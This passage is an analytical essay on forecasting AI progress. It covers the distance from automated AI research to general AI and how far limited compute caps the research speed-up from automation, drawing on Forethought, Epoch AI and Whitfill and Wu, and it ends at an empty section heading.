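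However, Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as having more data. If so, a data shortage would be less likely to stop progress. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that data improves in proportion to algorithms, although Eli Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make his forecasts a little later.

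A lack of data seems more likely to lengthen the distance than to make it impossible to cover. People become experts after seeing far less data than an AI model does, so learning from limited experience is possible. Nobody knows how much research it would take to give AI systems the same ability.

### What benchmark scores show

Models that do well on one kind of test mostly do well on the others, as we would expect if research ability and general ability were largely the same thing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number per model predicts its scores on 39 benchmarks very well. In a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks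 ranked the models identically.

These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at both chemistry and coding, even if skill at one doesn't improve skill at the other. Researchers also disagree about the number of common factors. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement partly to changes over time in the AI systems tested.

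Even a perfect correlation wouldn't make the distance zero. Suppose models score the same on a research test and a negotiation test and gain ten points a year on both, but top human experts score 50 on the first and 90 on the second. One factor would completely explain the models' scores, but they would match the experts at negotiation four years later than at research.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can put people above the models on one test and below them on the other, so the post uses four axes of skill instead. A forecaster therefore can't find the distance by subtracting an automated researcher's ECI score from a single human score.

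The units are also a problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much, since a small increase in score might reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. The value of the superelasticity, s, depends on the scale used for broad capability, so the same history of AI progress could give a negative s on one benchmark and zero on another.

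#### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test because people were far ahead of AI systems when it appeared. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all the environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best frontier model at the March release. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

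All three are scores for frontier models on the foundation's verified test. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The 62.7% figure is more useful for comparing models, but the difference shows how much a system's ability can depend on the software around the model.

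This result suggests that the distance is short. Within six months, and before anyone had automated AI research, AI systems made up most of a large deficit in exploring and learning unfamiliar rules. On the narrow view, one might have expected them to lack these abilities for years. Epoch AI's essay also describes agency in new situations as necessary for research, so this agency appears to be developing alongside research ability rather than long after it.

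But the narrow and broad model can explain the rise as well. A computer can check at once whether a player has solved an environment, and a developer can generate as many similar games for training as needed. Progress on an unfamiliar but easily checked task is weak evidence of progress on tasks that are hard to check. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 equalled "expert humans" in research taste, but the same limitation applies because the tasks had verifiable answers. A stronger test of the zero-distance view would compare AI systems with experienced people on work such as running a project for a year, where success is slow to appear and partly a matter of opinion.

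### Putting a number on the distance

Since benchmarks don't provide a usable scale, forecasters have measured the distance in time. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, assuming a fixed number of researchers, unchanged hardware, and no training run that uses more compute than the first milestone's system needed. This is the "human-only time". A forecaster then estimates separately how much faster automated research would make the same progress.

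Their estimate for the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher shows how the reasoning works. They divide it into four possibilities:

| What the step requires | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the coder can already do the research | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments that need no extra compute | 25% | 2 years |
| New training environments that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years |
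| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years |

They combine these into a 15% chance of zero years and, otherwise, a median of four years with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10. They allow for zero because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. The same reasoning applies to the step from automated research to general AI, so an estimate of that distance should also allow for zero.

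For later steps, Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for ideas becoming harder to find. They assume that each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies the value of the AI systems' research labour by the same amount. They estimate that when AI matches the median researcher at a leading company, this total will equal about 10 years of research at the 2025 rate. In their median case, reaching the level of the best researcher takes people another 5 years, which raises the total to 15 years, a factor of 1.5.

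They define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. Reaching that level takes two more 1.5-fold increases, from 15 years to about 34, so humans alone would need 19 years. If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the factor would be 2 and humans would need 60 years. Three professional forecasters gave a median of 11.5 years for the same step.

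#### From research to everything else

Kokotajlo and Lifland deal with breadth in their estimate of the final step, which extends an AI system's superiority from AI research to all cognitive tasks, and not in these two earlier steps. They guess that the final step would take about half as much progress as the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher. Half of that step equals the gap between the median and the best researcher, a factor of 1.5 in their median case.

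Kokotajlo and Lifland apply this guess to systems already far better than people at research. If breadth takes the same amount of progress at the earlier stage of a superhuman AI researcher, the guess also gives a rough distance from that stage to general AI. Raising the research total from 15 human-only years by a factor of 1.5 takes another 7.5 human-only years.

These are not yet years of AI progress at the recent pace. Later human-only years achieve less than earlier ones because the easy ideas have gone, and compute doesn't grow during them. In the last year before the total reaches 10, research raises it from 9 to 10, or by 11%. An increase by a factor of 1.5 equals about 3.8 years of software progress at that rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to training compute, so the distance is about 1.9 years of overall progress. The table repeats the calculation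 for other values, including both ends of their 80% interval for the step from median to best researcher:

| Median to best researcher, human-only | Research to general AI, human-only | Distance in years of AI progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 years | 0.5 |
| 5 years | 7.5 years | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 20 years | 3.3 |
| 25 years | 88 years | 5.9 |

Two years is a reasonable starting value, but it depends heavily on a guess about how much progress breadth needs. If breadth needed twice as much as Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose, the distance in the five-year row would be 3.8 years. They have added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

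The method also treats gaining general ability as a matter of doing more research of the usual kind. That works if AI systems lack only better learning algorithms. It works less well if they need new data from workplaces, because automated researchers could do ten years of thinking in a year but couldn't observe ten years of business decisions in that time. Some of the distance would then be time spent waiting for data, which faster research couldn't shorten.

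The AI Futures Project's newer model has the same weakness. It simulates research ability in detail, but the group calls the translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". In effect, the model places general AI a chosen number of steps above the best human researcher on a scale of research skill. It also represents a system's capability by a single number, effective compute, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* converts to an ECI score by assuming that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. The group admits in the update that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". A model of this kind can't represent a system that keeps getting better at research but remains a poor negotiator, so it could predict the start of the science-first period correctly and still be years wrong about its end.

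## Estimating how much automation speeds up AI research when computing power is limited

ASARA would multiply a company's research labour by 900 but not its supply of chips, so software progress would speed up by much less than 900 times. The most detailed published estimate is a factor of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. Whether that estimate is too high depends mainly on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

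### Why 900 times the labour gives a much smaller speed-up

Suppose a researcher spends two weeks designing and coding a test of a new training method, then waits two weeks for the company's chips to run it. An AI system that works 30 times as fast finishes the design and code in half a day. The chips still need two weeks, so the whole job takes about half as long. Running 30 copies of the system doesn't help much either, because they produce 30 tests in half a day but the chips can only run as many tests as before.

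Extra researchers also duplicate each other's work, and some discoveries have to come in sequence. Economists call this "stepping on toes". It reduces the gain from running more copies of an AI researcher more than the gain from running one faster, because one researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can build on each result in turn, while 30 researchers working in parallel may all try the same idea.

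Chan and colleagues note that a training run for a new model can take three months or more. A developer can avoid part of this wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by training more efficiently to reach the same ability sooner, but they say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### How Forethought arrived at a factor of 8

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the initial speed-up in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They compare several methods:

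| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Researchers' estimates of the total gain | 10× |
| Researchers' estimates of separate gains, combined | 28× |
| Researchers' estimates of the slowdown from having less compute | 21× |
| A list of specific gains, for a superhuman coder | 5× |
| A list of specific gains, for a superhuman AI researcher | 417× |
| A simple economic formula | 15× |

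The top two rows come from a survey of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies, who estimated the speed-up in overall AI progress if their companies had ASARA's supply of labour. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought doubles the mean to 10 for software, because it attributes half of recent progress to growing compute, which the extra labour wouldn't accelerate. When the same people estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the combined answer was nearly three times as high. They may have counted some gains twice.

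#### Ten times less compute

The figure of 21 comes from the supplement to AI 2027. According to Forethought, the AI researchers interviewed for it thought that ten times less compute would make their progress 40% slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that six AI safety researchers answered an informal poll on Slack, and that their median answer matched this, at 60% of their current speed. But safety research needs less compute than frontier development, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40% of current speed. They then extrapolated to 30 times less compute and got 22%.

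A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, and at 22% efficiency makes progress about 7 times as fast as before. After brainstorming what extra labour could do, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that having 30 times as many researchers would multiply progress by another 3, bringing the total to 21. Without the adjustment to the poll's answer, which is a guess about how safety research differs from frontier research, the total would be about 42.

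#### Adding up specific gains

Kokotajlo and Lifland also list ways a company could use abundant automated coding, such as concentrating its chips on the most valuable project. At present, giving all the chips to a team that normally has a fifth of them might make the team only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could go nearly 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this flexibility would speed up research as a whole by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments might speed it up by another factor of 1.2 to 2, and so might catching bugs early and stopping failed runs. More elaborate experiments would increase the speedup a little, and the blind spots that identical AI copies share would reduce it somewhat. Multiplying these factors gives about 5.8, which they round down to 5.

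The same method gives a 417-fold speedup for a superhuman AI researcher, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and settled on 25-fold after considering the surveys. Since their list of plausible gains produced a total they didn't believe, the smaller total from a shorter list is also somewhat suspect.

#### The formula

Forethought's formula treats faster thinking and extra copies separately:

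**speed-up = 30^0.5 × 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 5.5 × 2.8 ≈ 15**

The exponent 0.5 is the assumed share of software progress that depends on labour rather than on experiment compute. The exponent 0.6 is the penalty for researchers working in parallel, so it applies only to the number of copies. If thinking 30 times as fast were worth no more than having 30 times as many researchers, the penalty would apply to all the extra labour, and the speed-up would be 900^0.3, or about 8.

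That matches Forethought's median, which Forethought reached differently. It chose a figure below most of its estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have sped up research and found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives. The distribution is log-uniform from 2 to 32, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

The factor of 8 is relative to the pace from 2020 to 2024. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, which suggests that part of the speed-up had already happened. Multiplying the late-2026 pace by 8 would count that part twice.

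The factor also assumes ASARA's enormous supply of labour. A company whose first superhuman AI researcher was expensive to run might have only 30 times its previous labour, all of it from extra copies. The formula would then give a speed-up of 2.8 at the start of the science-first period, and a larger one once the system became cheaper or faster.

### The ceiling that fixed compute could impose

Under Forethought's formula, enough labour can produce any speed-up, however few chips there are. Sceptics doubt this because researchers eventually have to run experiments, and once automated researchers are making the best possible use of the chips, more thinking won't help.

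Economists describe such limits with a constant-elasticity production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, applies it to AI research:

**Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The weight α measures how much progress depends on compute, and ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If it is above 1, a company can make up for scarce compute with more labour fairly easily. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can add to progress.

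When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labour grows. So with compute fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ), no matter how many researchers there are or how fast they think. The table gives this ceiling for equal weights (α = 0.5). The last column applies the same formula to ASARA's labour, using Forethought's penalty for parallel work, under which 30 copies count as about 8 researchers.

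| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Speed-up from ASARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4× | 3.5× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6× | 4.3× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32× | 7.5× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024× | 10× |
| 1 | 0 | None | 15× |

An elasticity of 0.5 describes a researcher who spends half of each month waiting for chips. Even if design and coding took no time, the work could go at most twice as fast.

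Epoch AI has used the formula to argue against rapid acceleration. It cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that progress driven by software alone would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson was told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling on the speed-up anywhere from about 2 to 100 times.

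#### How much weight compute deserves

Equal weights are an assumption. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of frontier companies' research spending, with a central value of about two-thirds. In a competitive market, the share of spending on an input should reflect how much output depends on it. If α is two-thirds, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8, and the speed-up from ASARA falls from 7.5 to 3.5. Even at an elasticity of 1, where there is no ceiling, the speed-up falls from 15 to 6.

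A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, said the programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute", which also suggests a heavy weight for compute. Forethought's exponent of 0.5 implies a speedup of about 3 times for the same increase. But in an informal Twitter poll reported by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the median of 185 responses was between 1.2 and 2. Many of the respondents probably do work that needs less compute than training Gemini.

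#### The smaller, slower laboratory

The formula also helps to assess a thought experiment that Forethought gives as a reason to expect a large speed-up. In it, a frontier developer has 30 times fewer researchers, and each of them thinks 30 times more slowly. A staff of 1,000 would shrink to 33 people who each needed a month to do a day's thinking. If AI progress would then almost stop, labour must matter a great deal, and adding labour might help a great deal too. Chan and colleagues use a milder version, in which researchers are ten times fewer or think ten times more slowly, and expect progress to slow dramatically.

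They are probably right about the slowdown, but we can infer little from it about the speed-up. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.71, cutting labour by a factor of 900 makes progress about 190 times slower, while raising it by the same factor makes progress only about 5 times faster. The cut leaves too few people to plan experiments for the available chips, whereas the added researchers soon run out of chips for their experiments.

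### Evidence from AI companies' spending

Economists have measured elasticities mostly in industries such as manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate for frontier AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

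Their method relies on prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during this period. If compute and labour are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using a lot more compute per employee. If each is nearly useless without the other, the ratio should barely have changed. Whitfill and Wu assume that companies choose the cheapest mix for the research they want to do, which leads to the equation:

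**ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)**

The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and limited compute would put no ceiling on how much automation could speed up research.

But larger models may need larger experiments. Suppose a company's research compute and its biggest training run both grow tenfold. The company can still run only as many full-scale tests as before. Whitfill and Wu try a second version of their model, in which the scarce input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero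 would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

With equal weights, ASARA would make software progress about 80 times as fast if the elasticity is 2.58, but no faster if it is zero.

#### Why the result is inconclusive

The two versions treat the growth of training runs differently, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu say the version based on raw compute has better data. They also point out that if that version were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it did.

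The weakest data are those on research compute. Whitfill and Wu found a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though the second version is supposed to measure the effect of changing it. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the equation's close fit to the data is not strong evidence that it is correct.

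When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, the estimate from the first version drops from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every robustness test, but a value below 1 brings back the ceiling. At 0.89, the ceiling would be around 300 times the recent pace and would hardly affect the initial speed-up. Restricting the data to 2020 and later gives 1.49.

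The staff figures include operations and product employees as well as researchers, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages from sources such as job postings. No company in the data had close to 900 times as much labour per chip as its competitors, so even a precise estimate would have to be extrapolated far beyond the data.

#### The share of compute that goes to experiments

Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu use a ratio of one part research to three parts training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year of nine parts experiments to one part final training runs. Some of this 27-fold difference may come from different definitions, since a large trial run for a model that is never released could count as either training or research.

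Inference Magazine guesses that a company uses 60% of all its compute to serve customers, 30% to train its next model and 10% for experiments, though it calls this guess extremely rough. If that is right, a company could raise its experiment compute sevenfold by turning its customers away. With an exponent of 0.5, research would go about 2.6 times as fast. But the customers pay for the chips, so few companies could do this for long. A company that already uses most of its compute for experiments would have much less to reallocate.

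Automated researchers use chips that could otherwise run experiments, but running them still seems worthwhile. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a company with the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips could run 200,000 automated researchers on 5% of them. Even if experiments had only 10% of the chips and the automated researchers took half of those, the loss of experiments would slow progress by only about 30% under Forethought's formula, and the extra labour would more than make up for it. Inference Magazine argues that a company should run no automated researchers, and keep the chips for experiments, if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. That seems too strong, though the argument is more persuasive if the first automated researchers need far more compute to run.

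### Software progress that depended on growing compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much past software progress depended on growth in compute. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance.

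Most of the changes tested made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the individual gains together predicts that a modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer, but the measured gain from combining them was only 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for untested improvements still left the total gain below 100-fold.

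Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range they tested. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of 352-fold. A change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data adds a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together, the switch to transformers and this change account for 88% of the total gain of 3,360-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale. At small scale, total algorithmic progress over the decade might have been only about 20-fold.

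#### What follows if compute stops growing

Software gains of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 average about 2.1-fold a year. If only the remaining 12% of the logarithmic gain would have happened without growth in compute, progress without that growth would be about 9% a year. An eightfold speed-up would then only return software progress to its previous rate.

That reading is too pessimistic, because the transformer had a large advantage even before compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels. Compute growth alone could explain only the later rise to 352 times. A company with a fixed stock of chips in 2028 would already be working at a very large scale. If its automated researchers found a successor to the transformer, the company would immediately get the successor's full advantage at that scale. It would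 lose only the further gains from using the same algorithm on ever larger machines.

Finding the successor could be the harder problem. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm that is much better at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or even worse than its rivals. Automated researchers who ran small experiments to save computing power might therefore discard the best ideas.

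The extrapolation is long, though, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), tiny by 2023 standards. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the 352-fold figure could be sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, which few researchers have studied. They also leave out reasoning models, reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from these methods, and nobody knows whether their benefits depend on scale similarly.

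### How automated researchers could work around the shortage

Davidson accepts in Forethought's note that compute may become a bottleneck, but he expects it to be weaker than the manufacturing figures suggest. Economists typically estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, so applying the result to 900 times as much labour goes far beyond the tested range. The estimates also count only extra workers, while automated researchers might be cleverer and faster too. Finally, the estimates often cover a single year, and elasticities tend to be closer to 1 over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise to use whatever has become abundant. A factory may need decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise a research programme in days or weeks.

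More specifically, he replies that automated researchers could run smaller experiments, design each one more carefully and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could also work on improvements that need little compute, such as the programs that let a model use tools. And as algorithms became more efficient, the same chips could run more experiments with models of a given ability. But these efficiency gains would come after the initial speed-up, so they would do little to increase it.

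A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that their number is fixed. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This reply would be strong if past progress had come from finding new algorithms at a steady rate. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, growing scale also made existing algorithms more valuable, which could have hidden a slowdown in discovery.

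Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and automated research might improve the methods for doing so. They call the evidence mixed on whether compute would be a bottleneck, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models.

Davidson also argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, given everything that unlimited researchers could do. This leads him to a ρ between −0.2 and 0. The argument depends on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He adds that the choice of ρ within his range makes little difference in the early stages, when labour has grown 10-fold to 1,000-fold. It does affect the length of a science-first period, because the speed-up from ASARA varies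 across his range of ρ from 7.5 to 15 with equal weights, and from 3.5 to 6 if compute has a weight of two-thirds.

A factor of 8 is therefore a reasonable central estimate for a company with ASARA's supply of labour, but 4 fits the evidence about as well. A factor near 30 would require labour to replace compute more easily than most of this evidence suggests.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

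Ho and Whitfill think that further modelling of the existing data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. In company data, successful teams may have more chips because of their success, and randomisation would remove this problem. If a group with a tenth of the usual compute still made 60% of the usual progress, as the Slack poll suggests, the bottleneck would be weak. If it made only 20%, in line with the remark about Gemini, a large automated workforce would achieve much less.

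Another proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their ranking in larger ones. If they do, automated researchers could do most of their work with little compute. Ho and Whitfill would also vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider rapid acceleration less likely.

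Randomised budgets for human researchers would still cover only a small part of the relevant range. Whitfill has estimated elasticities from companies with thousands of staff at most, and no experiment can add 900 people for each existing employee. A developer could run a closer test with AI agents by putting 10, 100 and then 1,000 of them on the same research problem with the same chips, and measuring how quickly the gains fall off. Current agents are worse than good researchers at choosing experiments, so the test would probably understate what ASARA could do.

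Models published since then have not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute and training compute to future research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far compute limits their progress and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Such reports would replace the single press report behind Whitfill and Wu's data. They wouldn't show whether small experiments can guide frontier training. Testing that at full scale requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

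## Judging whether the speed-up grows or fades

An initial fourfold or eightfold speed-up applies only at the start of a science-first period. Automated researchers improve the software they run on, so the developer soon has more of them, or better ones. But they also use up the easiest ideas. If the gain in labour outweighs the growing difficulty, research keeps getting faster on the same chips, and general AI arrives sooner than it would at a constant pace. Otherwise the speed-up fades, possibly long before general AI arrives. The best-known estimates put these two effects close to balance, so fairly small changes in the assumptions determine whether the speed-up grows or fades.

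### One turn of the feedback loop

Suppose a company's automated researchers make its software twice as good, meaning that the same chips can now do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought shows what follows. With its median values, the steps are:

1. AI research labour doubles.
2. Experiment compute stays the same, so total research input rises by only 41%.
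3. The penalty for parallel work cuts the gain in the pace of progress to 23%.
4. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which slows progress by 16%.

Multiplying 1.23 by 0.84 gives about 1.035, so software improves 3.5% faster than before. The next doubling takes slightly less time than the last, and the process repeats.

The model consists of three equations:

**Ṡ = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)**

**R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1 − α)**

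**L = d × S**

S is the level of software and Ṡ is its rate of improvement. R is research input, which combines AI labour (L) with a constant amount of experiment compute (C). The exponent α (0.5) is the labour share and λ (0.6) is the parallel-work penalty, both from Forethought's speed-up formula. β (0.25) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The constants a, b, c and d only set the units and the starting pace. The third equation completes the feedback loop by making AI labour grow in proportion to software.

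These equations imply that the growth rate of software, Ṡ ÷ S, is proportional to S^(λα − β). Forethought rewrites the exponent using two quantities that are easier to estimate, p = λα and r = λα ÷ β, and gets a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))**

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. A second quantity, p, is the number of times the pace of progress would double if a company's research labour suddenly doubled. It affects how quickly the pace changes but not whether it rises or falls. Forethought uses a median of 0.3 for p and a range from 0.15 to 0.6.

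The table applies the rule with p at 0.3, an initial speed-up of 8, and r constant through ten doublings. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so ten doublings would take two and a half years at that pace.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Speed-up after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 0.35× |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 4.8× |
| 1 | Same length | 8× |
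| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 11× |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 36× |

The lowest and highest values of r in the table are the ends of Forethought's range. At 0.4, software progress after ten doublings would be slower than it was before automation. The pace changes much less when r is near 1. After ten doublings at an r of 0.8, a company would still be improving its software nearly five times as fast as before automation.

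#### Why the pace can't rise forever

If r stayed above 1 permanently, each doubling would take a fixed percentage less time than the last, and the doubling times would add up to a finite total. Software would then become infinitely good by a definite date, a result mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure whether anyone in the field believes this would happen. He shows that a singularity requires the "generation time", the time to go once around the feedback loop, to shrink rapidly toward zero. If training and testing a new AI system always takes at least a few weeks, only a limited number of generations can fit in a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite.

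General AI requires only a finite amount of progress, so the science-first period can end without a singularity. But the time each generation takes sets a minimum length for the period. If general AI is four generations beyond the first automated researchers and each generation takes at least a month, the period lasts at least four months, however high r is.

Forethought also tried a version of its model in which the company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, in this version it doubles after every six, and the results hardly change.

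### Estimating r from past research

Writing for Forethought in March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. If software efficiency doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once, r would be 2.

They began with how long efficiency took to double in different fields. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. It doubled every 4 to 6 months for translation, every 4 months for Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though these figures came from rougher studies of shorter periods.

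Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models. Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of these models doubled about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, but this leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning. The cost of running a language model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of 6 months as a compromise, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would make r greater than 1.

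A doubling every 6 months is a fourfold gain each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the yearly gain by the logarithm of yearly staff growth gives an r between about 1.3 and 2. But these companies' staff include people who do no research, and the companies were also adding chips. Some of the gain came from running more experiments, which automated researchers couldn't do with a fixed number of chips.

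#### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought tried to correct for such differences in its August 2025 model. It started from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, which it considers the best data available, and adjusted the result in five steps:

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Vision systems' training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI, not just cheaper AI (× 2) | 2.8 |
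| Add fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger machines to find new algorithms for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Software research will have used up many easy improvements by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments nearly triple r, and the downward ones cut it by more than two-thirds. Most of them are judgements based on little data. For the factor of 9/16, Forethought compared Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time for image recognition with OpenAI's 16-month figure, which comes from a method that holds capability fixed.

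The twofold adjustment for capability matters most. It means that a company that doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a better model benefits as much as if it could run four times as many copies of the old one. Forethought found support for a factor of 1.7 in toy machine-learning experiments and for 2.5 in studies of human productivity. With the other steps unchanged, a factor of 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, and 2.5 gives 1.5. Without any adjustment, r would be 0.6.

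Forethought also estimated r from gains in the efficiency of running AI systems alone, and got a range of 1 to 2. It concluded that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without capability gains. But that estimate leaves out the deductions for fixed experiment compute and fixed hardware. Applying them would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8, and the loss of easy improvements by 2030 would lower it further.

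Forethought's final range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which is a third of the median to three times the median, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. This puts the chance that r exceeds 1 at 58%, so the often-quoted figure of about 60% depends on the width of a range that Forethought chose by judgement. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself.

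#### What scarce compute does to r

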